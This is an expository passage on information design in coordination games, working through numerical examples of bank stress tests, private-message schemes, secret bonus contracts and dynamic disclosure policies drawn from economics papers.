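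With private signals and no test, the global-games argument selects a threshold strength, here 0.8, above which banks survive. A bank at the threshold needs a fifth of its investors, and their signals range from 0.7 to 0.9, so the marginal investor has a signal of 0.86. She thinks the bank is equally likely to have any strength from 0.76 to 0.96, which gives it an 80 percent chance of survival. She learns nothing from a pass unless it rules out some of the strengths she still considers possible, so the pass mark has to be slightly above 0.76. Pooling a bank of strength 0.6 with banks of strength 2 does not help, because the weaker bank's investors already know it isn't one of the strong ones. In this case, private information helps a regulator who stays silent but hurts one who runs a test with a single pass mark.

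### Certain about other investors, uncertain about the bank

Inostroza and Pavan prove that the regulator loses nothing by making all investors do the same thing. For any announcement rule, the regulator can work out which banks would survive the investors' worst response to it, then add a second announcement saying whether the bank in question is one of them. After that, either everyone lends or nobody does. The chance of default at each level of bank strength stays the same, no investor is worse off, and some are better off.

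A regulator who trusted investors could tell them what to do, but under adversarial selection extra information can create a new equilibrium in which some of them refuse to lend. Even good news about the bank doesn't guarantee that they will lend, because it also changes what investors think others believe.

The proof works because investors who learn that the bank would have survived rule out only the strengths at which it would have defaulted, which are exactly those at which lending would have lost them money. The relative likelihood of the remaining strengths does not change. At each round of the reasoning, anyone who would have lent before therefore still wants to lend, so at least as many people lend as under the original rule. Everyone now knows that this is enough to save the bank, so even those who had stayed out want to lend. If the bank would not have survived, investors learn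 that its strength is at most 1, and then nobody lending is an equilibrium.

After a pass, every investor can therefore predict what the others will do, but she must not be able to tell why they do it. Some lend because they think the bank would probably survive without them, and others lend because they count on the first group. If a pass made it common knowledge that the strength was between 0 and 1, there would be no first group to count on, and the worst response would be for nobody to lend. Inostroza and Pavan conclude that a stress test should remove doubt about how the market will react while leaving investors in disagreement about how sound the bank is.

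### When a pass or a fail is enough

The rule with the second announcement may still include other information, such as details of the bank's balance sheet. Inostroza and Pavan show that the regulator can drop these details if higher signals are always relatively more common at stronger banks, a condition called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Normally distributed errors satisfy it. Under this condition, an investor who is more optimistic than another before the announcement is still more optimistic afterwards, whatever the regulator announces.

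In that case, the worst response always has a cutoff, where everyone with a signal above it lends and everyone below it refuses. To get everyone to lend, a message must make the investor at any such cutoff expect a gain from lending. If several messages each meet this condition, their average does too, so the regulator can merge them into a single "pass".

When the property fails, extra detail can save more banks. In one of Inostroza and Pavan's examples, all strengths from −1 to 2 are equally likely, and each investor's signal is either "high" or "low". Stronger banks produce more high signals overall, but within the range from 5/6 to 7/6, stronger banks produce more low signals. An investor lends only if she thinks the bank's probability of survival exceeds c, a number slightly above 1/2.

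Suppose the regulator passes every bank that investors could save, meaning those with a strength above 0. Half of these have a strength above 1 and can survive without help, and an investor's signal doesn't change that figure. An investor who expects the others to refuse therefore puts the chance of survival at 1/2, which is too low to justify lending, so nobody lends. Now suppose the regulator also announces whether a bank that passed is in the middle range from 5/6 to 7/6. If it isn't, investors with high signals think it has an 8/15 chance of surviving without help, so they lend, and investors with low signals lend too because they can count on that support. If it is, investors with low signals put that chance at 2/3, so they lend, and investors with high signals can count on their support. The more detailed test saves every bank above 0, which no pass/fail test can do.

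### When a weaker bank should pass and a stronger one fail

Even when a pass/fail test is best, it may fail some banks that are stronger than ones it passes. In the numerical case above with private signals, the best single pass mark is 0.76. A better test passes banks between 0.72 and 0.75 and banks above 0.761, and fails the rest. At every possible cutoff, the investor expects to gain by lending after a pass, so everyone lends. A bank of strength 0.74 now passes and survives, while one of strength 0.755 fails and defaults. Compared with the single pass mark, this test saves an extra range of banks 0.03 wide and gives up the range between 0.76 and 0.761, which is 0.001 wide.

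It works because the pass mark depended on one investor, whose signal was 0.86. She knew that the bank's strength was at least 0.76, so also passing banks with strength below 0.75 doesn't affect her. Investors with lower signals must consider those weaker banks, but they had somewhat more incentive than they needed. The gap between the two ranges also stops investors from all becoming sure that the bank is one of the weaker ones, and sure that the others are sure too.

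Inostroza and Pavan give two conditions that, together with the monotone likelihood ratio property, make it best to pass exactly the stronger banks:

- The investor at the highest cutoff that could arise must think it possible that the bank is beyond saving, so that passing extra weak banks always affects her. Normal errors guarantee this, but small bounded errors like those in the numerical case do not.
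- The regulator's benefit from preventing a default must rise quickly enough with the bank's strength. If she only wants as few defaults as possible, she may prefer to save a larger number of weaker banks.

The conditions are sufficient, and Inostroza and Pavan show that they are fairly tight. They construct cases in which one condition fails and a test with several pass ranges does strictly better than a single pass mark. In a case with normal errors and a regulator who values every rescue equally, the best deterministic tests alternate between many narrow pass and fail ranges when investors' signals are precise. Such a test would be hard to defend to a bank that failed while a weaker one passed. Several ranges can be better because investors have private information and also need to coordinate. A single pass mark is best if investors have no private signals, or if there is just one investor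 and that investor gains when the bank survives. In an earlier version of the paper, Pavan and Inostroza also find that greater uncertainty in the market can make the best test tougher or more lenient, depending on the securities that banks issue.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Preparing for the worst equilibrium leaves a designer worse off if people would have chosen a better one. In the worked example, the test that guarantees 0.4 fails the venture 60 percent of the time, and after a fail nobody joins. If everyone would have joined at 0.3 anyway, running the test cuts participation by more than half. The same caution makes the stress test strict: a regulator who trusted investors would pass every bank above 0, while one who expects their worst response sets the pass mark at 0.76 in the numerical case.

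Inostroza and Pavan reply that policymakers who worry about runs typically don't trust the market to behave favourably. If the regulator passed every bank above 0.5 and investors with private signals responded in the worst way, every bank between 0.5 and 0.8 would default after passing the test.

In the worked example, the designer can use a gentler test that splits the belief of 0.3 into 1/4, with probability about 0.9, and just above 3/4, with probability just under 0.1. Everyone joining is an equilibrium after either result, so the best case is still 1, and the guarantee is about 0.1, which is better than silence. Suppose she trusts people to all join with probability q whenever "all join" and "none join" are both equilibria. The gentler test then gives her about 0.1 + 0.9q and the cautious one 0.4, so the gentler test is better if q is above 1/3.

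Trust is hardest to justify at a belief of 1/4, so that bar is higher than it seems. At that belief, joining is worthwhile only if everyone else joins, and the smallest doubt sends participation to zero. At a belief of 0.7, joining is worthwhile if just over a tenth of the others are expected to join. If people play the risk-dominant action instead, they join at beliefs above 1/2, and the best test succeeds with probability 0.6, as in the prosecutor's problem. The objection is therefore weak unless the designer is ignoring evidence that people tend to coordinate well.

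The assumption about which equilibrium occurs can also reverse the advice, not just make it stricter. In a bank-run example from *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), a regulator chooses how similar depositors' information should be. She wants it to be less similar if she expects the largest run that is an equilibrium, and more similar if she expects the smallest.

Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, propose that the designer first find all the policies that do best in the worst case, then use her best guess about how people will behave to choose among them. Their worst case is harsher than the one used so far, because outside sources can also release whatever information would hurt her most. In the worked example, only full disclosure does best in this worst case, so she has no choice to make. It leaves nothing for others to reveal and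 guarantees 0.3. A pass that lifts the belief to just above 3/4 is nearly worthless, because a little bad news from elsewhere would usually bring it back to 3/4, where nobody may join.

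## Private signals in a one-shot game

A public test can guarantee only a probability of just under 0.4 that everyone joins, because everyone holds the same belief after the result. If the designer instead sends each person a separate message before they all choose, people don't know what the others have heard, and she can choose the messages so that this uncertainty makes them willing to join. In *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, Morris and colleagues worked out how high a probability she can guarantee this way, which is just under 0.6 in the worked example.

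### Counting only on those who come earlier

In the worked example with two players, a player in the good state gains 1/2 by joining alone and 3/2 by joining with the other player. In the bad state, she loses 3/2 by joining alone and 1/2 by joining with the other player.

Suppose the designer passes every good venture and 40 percent of bad ones. A venture passes with probability 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58, and a pass raises the probability that it is good from 0.3 to 0.517. If players learned only that the venture had passed, each would expect to lose 0.466 by joining alone and gain 0.534 by joining with the other, so "neither joins" would still be an equilibrium.

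Suppose the designer approaches the players one at a time, in an order set by a coin toss, and asks each to join. A player doesn't know whether she is first or second. If she expects the other player to join only if that player was asked before her, she loses 0.466 when she is first and gains 0.534 when she is second. The two cases are equally likely, so she gains 0.034 on average and agrees to join.

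Morris and colleagues call this property sequential obedience. It requires a random order of the players, which may depend on the state, such that each player strictly gains from joining when she doesn't know her place in the order and expects only those ahead of her to join. The order is used only in the calculation, and the players still choose at the same time.

The designer implements the imaginary order by sending each player a number. From the 0.58 of cases that pass, she sets aside 0.01, all of them good ventures, and in these she sends both players the number 1. In the other 0.57, she draws a whole number n from a distribution so spread out that each value is very unlikely. She then tosses a coin to decide which player gets n and which gets n + 1.

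A player who receives a 1 is almost certainly in the case set aside, where the venture is good, so she joins whatever the other does. A player who receives a 2 knows that the other has a 1 or a 3, with practically equal odds, and that a player with a 1 joins. She believes the state is good with probability 0.29/0.57 = 0.509. Even if a player with a 3 stays out, she gains at least 1/2 + 1.018 − 3/2 = 0.018 by joining, so she joins too. A player with a 3 can therefore expect a player with a 2 to join, and the same reasoning applies to each higher number in turn. If the venture fails the test, both players know it is bad and stay out. In the game's only equilibrium, both players join with probability 0.58.

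Numbers above 1 give no further information about the venture, because the designer draws them without regard to its quality. They matter only because each player thinks the other is as likely as not to be one step closer to the case where joining is safe. The electronic mail game has the same structure, but its contagion spreads the safe action.

The designer can get arbitrarily close to 0.6 but cannot reach it. If each player counts only on those ahead of her to join, the two players' gains sum to 1/2 + 3/2 = 2 in the good state and −3/2 − 1/2 = −2 in the bad state. Each player's average gain must be positive, so the sum must also be positive on average. The probability that the state is bad and both join must therefore be below 0.3, the probability of the good state. Getting only one player to join in the bad state would not help, because it lowers the sum by 3/2, rather than 2, for half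 the participation.

### The theorem and the dominant state

The theorem covers any finite number of players with two actions and strategic complements. Call an outcome a list of how likely each combination of actions is in each state. If an outcome occurs in the smallest equilibrium under some set of messages, Morris and colleagues prove that it meets three conditions:

- The probabilities of the states match the prior.
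- Each player wants to follow her instruction if the others follow theirs. This is obedience, and together with the match to the prior it is all that the best case requires.
- The outcome satisfies sequential obedience.

To see why the last condition is necessary, suppose that, for any given set of messages, nobody joins at first. Let the players switch one at a time, each at the messages where she strictly gains, and record the order. Each player who switches gains even if only those who switched before her join. She still gains on average if she doesn't know which of those messages she received, so the recorded order satisfies sequential obedience.

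Conversely, the scheme with the numbers works for any outcome that meets the three conditions, provided that all players join with some positive probability, however small, in the dominant state. Morris and colleagues give an example with two players and three equally likely states. Joining always loses 2 in the first state and always gains 1 in the third. In the middle state, a player who joins loses 1 if she is alone and gains 2 if both join. Suppose the designer wants both to join in the middle state only. If a coin toss decides who joins first, each player gains 1/2 on average, so the outcome is sequentially obedient. But a player who is told to join then knows that she is in the middle state, where "neither joins" is also an equilibrium. The designer has to let them join in the third state as well, so that some players have a reason to join even alone.

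The contagion also needs enough different messages. If staying out together is a strict equilibrium in every state except the dominant one, and the designer can use only a fixed number of messages, her guarantee shrinks to zero as the dominant state becomes less likely. With no limit on the number of messages, the contagion can work even when the dominant state is very unlikely.

The theorem concerns the smallest equilibrium, but a designer who wants participation can require a unique equilibrium without reducing participation if there is also a state in which staying out is dominant. For any outcome she can guarantee, or come arbitrarily close to guaranteeing, there is one with at least as much participation that she can approach using messages that produce a unique equilibrium. With more than two actions, a version of sequential obedience is still necessary, but Morris and colleagues leave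 open when it is sufficient.

### When unequal players should act alike

The best guarantee in the worked example has everyone do the same thing, as one would expect when everyone has the same payoffs. Morris and colleagues show that this can hold even when payoffs differ. In their leading example, investing costs one player 7 and the other 8. Each gets 3 if the other also invests and a further 9 if the state is good, and the two states are equally likely. The designer wants as many investors as possible.

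| Expected number of investors | Public messages | Private messages |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Guarantee | just under 1.29 | just under 1.5 |

In the best case with private messages, the low-cost player always invests and the high-cost player invests in nine cases out of ten. In the best outcome the designer can guarantee, both invest in the good state and in half of the bad cases, and otherwise neither does. The difference in costs then affects only the imaginary order, in which the low-cost player comes first two thirds of the time. After good news, both players believe the state is good with probability 2/3. The low-cost player then loses 1 if she invests alone and gains 2 if both invest, so coming first two thirds of the time gives her an average of exactly zero. The high-cost player loses 2 if she invests alone and gains 1 if both invest, and because she comes first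 one third of the time, her average is also zero.

The result applies to games with a potential, meaning that when players in a group switch to joining one after another, their total gain is the same in any order. That total is the group's potential. In the investment example, the potential of both investing is 6 in the good state (2 + 4 in one order, 1 + 5 in the other) and −12 in the bad one. The designer can therefore include half as much probability of the bad state as of the good one.

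Under two convexity conditions, the designer does best when everyone acts alike. First, the potential of any group must be at most its share of the players times the potential of everybody, which holds if the players aren't too different. Second, her value from a group joining must be at most its share of the players times her value from everybody joining, at least where that group has a higher potential than everybody. Both conditions hold if she wants the largest expected share of joiners and the players are identical. She then gets everyone to join in all states where the potential of everybody is positive. She also adds states where it is negative until the average potential falls to zero, starting with those that reduce it least relative to the benefit they bring her.

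### A large population

With a large population, a person who doesn't know her place in the order thinks every share of people ahead of her is equally likely, as the marginal person does in a global game. Her average gain is 1/2 + 2μ − 3/2 = 2μ − 1, so the belief μ after a pass must exceed 1/2. By the averaging rule, a belief of 0.3 can rise to 1/2 with a probability of at most 0.6. The designer gets just under 0.6 by passing every good venture and just under three sevenths of the bad ones, and she no longer has to assume that people play the risk-dominant action.

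Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022) built suitable messages for a large population in *Implementation via Information Design Using Global Games*. In their model, quality varies continuously, and the designer passes every venture above some threshold. If the gain from joining is again A + y, where y is the venture's quality, the average quality of the passed ventures must be at least −1/2. The two-state example gives the same condition, since a good venture has y = 1/2 and a bad one has y = −3/2, and their average is −1/2 when the designer passes equal amounts of each, 0.3 and 0.3.

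The construction begins with a public pass or fail. The designer then gives each passed venture a random score, reserving the top scores for ventures so good that joining is best whatever others do. Each person sees the score with a small private error. People with the highest signals join regardless, which leads people with slightly lower signals to join, and so on down. In an ordinary global game, this contagion would stop where quality became too low. Here it never stops, because every score below the top group represents the same mixture of good and bad ventures, and the marginal person always gains a little by joining.

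The contagion can take many rounds of reasoning. Suppose the designer again passes 0.58 of cases and reserves the top 0.01 for good ventures, and that scores run from 0 to 0.58 with errors of at most 0.005. The marginal person below the top group gains only 0.018, so each round lowers the border by less than 0.0002, and it takes more than 3,000 rounds to reach the bottom. If the designer passes only 0.5 of cases, the marginal gain rises to 0.18 and about 240 rounds are enough.

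A designer who chooses the signals can get people to join much more often than they would if the signals were left to chance. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 1/2. If people received very precise private signals of quality, they would join when quality exceeded −1/2, which is 40 percent of the time. The designer needs only the *average* quality of the passed ventures to exceed −1/2, so she can pass nearly every venture above −3/2, which is nearly 80 percent of all ventures. Some of these have a quality below −1, and people would lose by joining them even if everyone joined.

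In the two-state example, too, the higher guarantee leaves the players worse off. If staying out pays zero, each person expects 0.3 under the best private messages, compared with 0.4 under the best public test, because people join bad ventures more often.

### Exaggerating a little to some people

*Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (Li, Song and Zhao, 2022) studies a designer who defends a regime, such as a currency peg or an authoritarian government, against attack. The regime has a strength between 0 and some number above 1, and survives if the share of people who attack does not exceed its strength. An attacker bears a cost and receives 1 if the regime falls. Here the designer wants people not to attack, and not attacking is dominant when the strength is above 1.

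In one of their examples, the cost of attacking is 1/6 and the regime's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.1. Assuming people hold back when they are indifferent, a person holds back if she thinks the regime's chance of falling is at most one in six. With a public test, the designer can save only regimes stronger than 0.98. If everyone attacked after a pass, regimes between 0.98 and 1 would fall, and they make up exactly a sixth of those that pass.

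Private messages save many more regimes. If the strength is above 1, everyone receives message 1. If it is between 0.8 and 1, a share of people equal to the strength receives message 2, and the rest receive message 1. Someone with message 1 thinks there is a one-in-six chance that the strength is below 1, so she holds back even if she expects everyone else to attack. At a strength of 0.9, for example, 10 percent of people receive message 1 and hold back, so at most 90 percent attack and the regime survives.

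People with message 2 can work this out, so for them a regime between 0.8 and 1 is as safe as one above 1. The designer can use these regimes as cover for slightly weaker ones, between 0.67 and 0.8, by sending message 2 to some people and message 3 to others. She repeats this for weaker and weaker regimes. Li and colleagues call this scheme local obfuscation, because each person is told either roughly how strong the regime is or a slight exaggeration of it.

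| Messages available | Regimes that survive |
|---|---|
| Public test | strength above 0.98 |
| Two private messages | strength above 0.80 |
| Three private messages | strength above 0.67 |
| Four private messages | strength above 0.61 |
| Unlimited private messages | strength above 0.59 |

If different people can receive different messages, two messages achieve much of what unlimited messages can. Li and colleagues prove that with a limited number of messages, local obfuscation is the only optimal scheme, unless the designer can save every regime. This scheme makes people act differently from one another. For example, with two messages and a regime strength of 0.9, 90 percent of people attack and the regime still survives. With unlimited messages, by contrast, it is best in this class of games for everyone to do the same thing.

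Local obfuscation has the greatest advantage over a public test when almost no regime could survive an attack by everyone. If a regime's strength were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to just above 1, a public test would save almost no regimes, while local obfuscation would save all those with strength above 2/3.

Even with unlimited private messages, the regime survives much less often than in the best case, where it always survives because "nobody attacks" is an equilibrium if the designer says nothing. When strengths go up to 1.1, the regime survives with probability 0.47 under the best private messages and 0.11 under the best public test.

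### Paying people and keeping the terms secret

A designer who can pay people can combine payments with private information about how much each person is paid. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2021) studies a firm that privately offers workers bonuses if a joint project succeeds. The firm wants the only equilibrium to be one in which everyone works.

In their simplest example, two workers each have a task, and the project succeeds only if both tasks get done. Suppose, for illustration, that effort costs 1 and ensures that a worker's task gets done, while a worker who shirks still gets it done half the time. If the other works, effort raises the chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 for success is enough to motivate it. If the other shirks, effort raises the chance only from 1/4 to 1/2, so the bonus has to be 4.

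If a firm trusts its two workers to choose the good equilibrium, it pays each a bonus of 2, for a total of 4. To guarantee that equilibrium with publicly announced bonuses, it pays slightly more than 6. It offers one worker about 4, so that she works whatever the other does, and the other about 2, because he can count on her to work.

With private offers, the firm can draw one of three pairs of bonuses with equal probability, 4 and 8/3, 8/3 and 8/3, or 8/3 and 2, and show each worker only their own. A first worker who sees 4 works whatever the second does. A second worker who sees 8/3 thinks the first is equally likely to have 4 or 8/3. A one-half chance that she works is just enough to make effort worthwhile, so he works too if the firm adds a tiny amount to his bonus. A first worker who sees 8/3 can then reason the same way about the second, and a second worker who sees 2 knows that the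 first is working. This scheme costs about 5.56 on average. Longer chains bring the cost down towards 5.33, with each worker almost always receiving about 8/3.

Private offers therefore close a third of the gap between 6 and 4. They close the same fraction in the venture example, where they raise the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.6 and the best case is 1. The firm's best private scheme also pays identical workers the same, whereas with public contracts it would have to treat them differently.

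All of these schemes rely on people not comparing messages. Halac and colleagues find that if workers can show each other their contracts, the firm can do no better than with public bonuses, which may help explain why many employers forbid staff to discuss pay. Similarly, Morris and colleagues find that with pure information, a designer who fears that players may share messages in whatever way suits her least can do no better than with public announcements. In the venture example, her guarantee falls back to 0.4.

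### Why a gap remains

In the worked example, the private guarantee is 2μ for a starting belief μ up to 1/2, and 1 above that. The best-case value reaches 1 at μ = 1/4, so the gap between the two at μ = 0.3 is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for public messages. The gap is widest at μ = 1/4, where it is 1/2, and closes at μ = 1/2.

In the best case, each person joins because she expects everyone else to. To guarantee that people join, the designer has to start with those who would join even if they expected nobody else to, and then add people who count only on those before them. She can keep people from knowing their place in this order, but she can't make everyone believe that most of the others are ahead. Because people share a prior and update it correctly, their beliefs about their place must be right on average, and the average person in a large population has half of the others ahead of her.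 In the worked example, joining is worth 2μ − 1/2 to someone who counts on everyone and 2μ − 1 to someone who counts on half. When the belief μ is between 1/4 and 1/2, joining is worthwhile for someone who counts on everyone but not for someone who counts on half, so no set of messages can guarantee that everyone always joins.

The gap disappears in games where people prefer to do what others don't. The reason lies in the shape of the potential, which for a large population is the sum of the gains as people join one after another. In the venture example, the potential is A²/2 + (2μ − 3/2)A. At a belief of 0.3, it is 0 when nobody joins, falls to −0.405 when 90 percent join, and rises slightly to −0.4 when everyone does. Both ends are local peaks, and both are equilibria. For the congested road, where the gain from driving is 2μ − A, the potential is 2μA − A²/2. At the same belief, its single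 peak is at A = 0.6, which is the only equilibrium.

*Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* proves that if the potential is strictly concave in every state, like that of the road, then for any way of sending messages, the game has only one equilibrium outcome. The designer can then just tell people what to do. In one example, firms decide whether to enter a market in which the price is 1 minus the share who enter. The cost of production is 0 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4. To maximise total profit, the designer tells a random three quarters of the firms to enter when the cost is low, and a random quarter when it is high. Total expected profit is 1/8, compared with zero under public information. The firms told to stay out are indifferent about entering, but the game has no other equilibrium outcome, because extra entry would push down the price and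 make entering unprofitable.

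## Writing a policy that responds to play over time

In a one-shot game, the designer has to speak before anyone acts, so she must settle people's doubts about one another in advance. If people act at different times, she can watch what they do and speak only when she needs to. *Informational Puts*, by Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui, studies such a game. The venture is the same as before, except that people can't join or leave whenever they like.

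### Choices that last for a while

Each person has a clock that ticks at random, independently of everyone else's, at an average rate of λ ticks a year. She can switch between joining and staying out only when her clock ticks. While she is in, her gain relative to being out is A + 2θ − 3/2 per year, where A is the share of people who are in at that moment. She discounts the future at the rate r, which equals λ in the worked example.

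Economists have used this kind of revision friction at least since Calvo's 1983 model, in which firms can reset their prices only occasionally. Koh and colleagues also have in mind creditors who can withdraw money only when their own contracts expire, and consumers who can only occasionally switch products.

Each person's clock ticks at random, but in a very large population the share of clocks that tick in any given week is certain. If everyone who can join does so, the share still outside shrinks at the rate λ, and about 37 percent of it remains after the average time between ticks. If everyone who can leave does so, the share inside shrinks in the same way. Participation can change quickly but not instantly, so the designer has time to respond.

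Everybody sees how many people are participating and hears every announcement, and nobody has private information, so all players hold the same belief μ at every moment. The designer's policy specifies which test she will run next after any history of participation and beliefs, and it may include long periods without announcements. Each test must satisfy the averaging rule.

An equilibrium here must be subgame perfect, meaning that people's plans are best replies after every history, including unexpected ones. The designer's objective can be any measure that rises with participation during play, such as the discounted average of participation. Her best-case and worst-case values are defined as before.

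### The two boundaries

Suppose a person's clock ticks when the share inside is A. The chance that she is still stuck with her choice after s years is e^(−λs), and discounting multiplies this by e^(−rs). With r = λ, she gives the moment s years ahead a weight of e^(−2λs), so she cares most about participation in the near future.

If everyone joins from now on, the share still outside after s years is (1 − A)e^(−λs). Its average under her weights is

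∫ 2λe^(−2λs) · (1 − A)e^(−λs) ds = 2(1 − A)/3.

She will face an average participation of 1 − 2(1 − A)/3, and the average gain from joining is 1 − 2(1 − A)/3 + 2μ − 3/2. This is zero at

μ = 1/4 + (1 − A)/3.

At or below this belief she has no reason to join even if everyone joins from now on. These pairs of belief and participation make up the lower dominance region.

If everyone leaves from now on, participation after s years is Ae^(−λs), which averages 2A/3. The average gain from joining is then 2A/3 + 2μ − 3/2, and it is zero at

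μ = 3/4 − A/3.

Above this belief she joins even if everyone else is on the way out, so these pairs make up the upper dominance region.

The prospect of news does not move either boundary. On average, news leaves the belief about the state unchanged, so it can affect her only by changing what others do, and the two calculations already assume the best and the worst that others can do.

| Share inside | Staying out is best at or below | Joining is best above |
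|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| 3/4 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.750 |

In the one-shot game, beliefs from 1/4 to 3/4 left the outcome open. Here the open strip is only 1/6 wide at each level of participation, because a person knows that some of the crowd she sees now will still be there next month. For other values of r and λ, the 1/3 in both formulas becomes (r + λ)/(2r + 4λ). If people can revise only very rarely, this fraction is close to 1/2, the two boundaries nearly meet at 3/4 − A/2, and almost no beliefs leave the outcome open once current participation is known. If they can revise very often, the fraction is close to 1/4, and the strip widens to about 1/4.

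Suppose everyone is in and the belief is 0.3, which lies between 0.25 and 0.417. If everyone stays, each person gains 0.1 a year by being in. If everyone leaves when their clock ticks, participation averages 2/3 over the time a person is stuck with her choice, and she loses 0.233 a year by being in. Both patterns are equilibria when the designer has no policy.

The bad pattern also quickly becomes irreversible. At a belief of 0.3, the lower boundary is at a participation of 0.85. If clocks tick once a year on average and everyone who can leave does, participation falls to 0.85 in about two months. After that, nobody would come back without good news, even if they were sure that everyone else would.

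News that nobody controls would also leave only one equilibrium, though not necessarily the one the designer wants. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) studies firms that choose between automating work and augmenting it, and can revise their choice only at random moments. If business conditions fluctuate continuously and in public, a theorem of Frankel and Pauzner implies one equilibrium, in which a single line separates the conditions where revising firms augment from those where they automate. Koh, in *Research Statement*, summarises the theorem as always selecting the risk-dominant equilibrium. The venture's designer wants the dividing line to run along the lower boundary, so that people join wherever joining could make sense.

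### Silence and a moving target

The policy that achieves this has three rules. Under the first, the designer sets a target for participation that starts at the current share and rises towards 1 as fast as participation would if everyone joined at their next tick. From a starting share of 1/2, for example, the target reaches 0.82 after one average gap between ticks. She releases no information as long as actual participation stays within a small tolerance of the target and the belief is above the lower boundary.

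Participation can fall short of the target but can't exceed it, because the target is calculated as if everyone joins as soon as possible. The designer compares total participation with the target, so she doesn't need to know who has left.

When everyone is in, the target stays at 1. At a belief of 0.3 everyone remains in, she stays silent for ever, and she gets a participation of 1, which is as good as the best case. She only has to be ready to release information to get rid of the bad equilibrium, whereas the usual view of coordination games is that a policymaker has to release a substantial amount. Koh and colleagues mention Mario Draghi's promise, as president of the European Central Bank, to do "whatever it takes", which people often cite as a case where an announcement moved markets from one equilibrium to another.

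### The signal when participation falls short

The second rule applies when the shortfall reaches the tolerance while the belief is still above the lower boundary. She immediately runs a test that very likely gives a good result, which raises the belief slightly, but in rare cases gives a bad one, which lowers the belief halfway to the lower boundary. She then resets the target to current participation and goes silent again.

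A bad test result lowers belief in the venture only halfway, because the designer would not want to run a test that might end all hope of its success. She can always test again from the lower belief.

The sizes depend on D, the distance from the current belief to the lower boundary. With everyone in and a belief of 0.3, D is 0.05. The main text of the paper only says that the tolerance should be a small constant times D². The appendix gives a formula that works in the proof:

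tolerance = δ̄ · λC · D / (4L + 4LM/D).

Each of its constants has a meaning in the example:

- L is the rate at which the gain from joining rises with participation, which is 1.
- C is a floor on what joining is worth in the good state, from one tick to the next, if everyone joins from now on. The worst starting point is an empty venture, where participation averages 1/3 and the gain averages 5/6 a year. The weights e^(−2λs) add up to 1/(2λ), so C = 5/(12λ) and λC = 5/12.
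- M is the ratio of the belief's rise after a good result to the tolerance. The proof sets it to twice the slope of the lower boundary, so here it is 2/3.
- δ̄ is a safety factor below 1. Here it is 1/2.

The tolerance is therefore 0.5 × (5/12) × 0.05 / (4 + 53.3), or about 0.00018, which is 182 people in a million. If that many people are missing, the designer runs the test. A good result raises the belief by two thirds of the tolerance, from 0.3 to about 0.30012, and a bad result lowers it by 0.025, to 0.275. By the averaging rule, the good result must have probability 0.025/0.02512, or 99.5 percent.

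People learn almost nothing from a test like this. One that works returns a warning with probability 0.499 percent if the venture is bad and 0.442 percent if it is good. The table shows how the sizes change with the belief when everyone is participating.

| Belief | Shortfall that triggers a test | Belief after a good result | Belief after a bad result | Chance of a good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
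| 0.26 | 0.0008% | 0.260005 | 0.255 | 99.9% |
| 0.30 | 0.018% | 0.30012 | 0.275 | 99.5% |
| 0.35 | 0.07% | 0.35045 | 0.300 | 99.1% |
| 0.40 | 0.14% | 0.40096 | 0.325 | 98.7% |

The closer the belief is to the lower boundary, the sooner she has to act. Near the boundary, people gain little from joining even if all goes well, so a small drop in participation can deter them. After a bad result at 0.3, the distance to the boundary halves to 0.025 and the tolerance drops to about 0.005 percent.

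The designer would act very early. Suppose again that clocks tick once a year on average. Participation falls 0.018 percent short after about an hour and a half if everyone whose clock ticks leaves, and after about a week if only one in a hundred of them does.

M is chosen so that a good result more than offsets the effect of a drop in participation. When participation drops by x, the lower boundary rises by x/3, so people are closer to giving up. A good result then raises the belief by 2x/3, so people end up further from the lower boundary than they were before anyone left.

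A single large test could lift the belief straight past 0.417, where joining is best whatever others do. But if a bad result must not take the belief below 0.275, such a test succeeds only 18 percent of the time, which would do little to reassure someone who fears that others are about to leave. Tests that aim for a small rise are much more likely to succeed.

People stay in because they are confident about the next step: joining now is worthwhile if those who choose just after a good result will join. The proof that they will join starts in the upper dominance region and works down. The policy does not rely on the small tests to raise the belief that far. If people kept leaving whatever the results, the designer would need more than 500 good results in a row at these test sizes before the belief and participation entered the region, and the chance of that is only about 1 percent.

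The numbers are also stricter than they need to be, because the proof assumes the worst at several points, for instance that everyone leaves after a bad result. Koh and colleagues note that there is some freedom in choosing the sizes. Raising δ̄ towards 1 would allow nearly twice the shortfall. A tolerance of 182 people in a million is enough to prove that some policy works, but a designer in practice might be able to use a much looser one.

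The same rule covers ventures with more than two possible states. The belief is then a list of probabilities, and the designer moves it only along the straight line that joins it to certainty about the dominant state, so each result changes the probability of the dominant state and keeps the odds among the other states the same. If people think the venture is good with probability 0.30, middling with 0.40 and bad with 0.30, a result that raises the probability of good, the dominant state, to 0.37 lowers the others to 0.36 and 0.27. Along any such line the problem has the same form as the one with two states. D is the distance back along the line to the lower dominance region or to the point where the dominant state has probability zero, whichever comes first.

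### Getting out of the lower dominance region

The promise of a test can't help if joining is a mistake even when everyone joins. Suppose the belief is 0.3 but only half the population is in, so the lower boundary is 5/12, or about 0.417. Everyone whose clock ticks will leave. The designer now has to release real information. Under the third rule, she should do so immediately, with a single precise test that has the highest possible probability of lifting the belief just past the boundary.

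The averaging rule gives the escape probability. If the belief moves to 5/12 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, then p × 5/12 = 0.3, so p is 0.72. With two states, the escape probability is always the current belief divided by the boundary. The best test passes every good venture and just under 60 percent of bad ones. After a pass, the belief is slightly above the boundary and the first two rules take over, so participation climbs from 1/2 towards 1. After a fail, everyone knows that the venture is bad and leaves.

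The belief stays constant during the climb while the lower boundary falls from 0.417 towards 0.25, so the designer's position gets safer without any action from her. If she aims for a pass probability of 0.71 instead of 0.72, the belief is 0.4225. At first she can tolerate a shortfall of only about three people in a million. Once nearly everyone is in, she can tolerate about 1,800 in a million.

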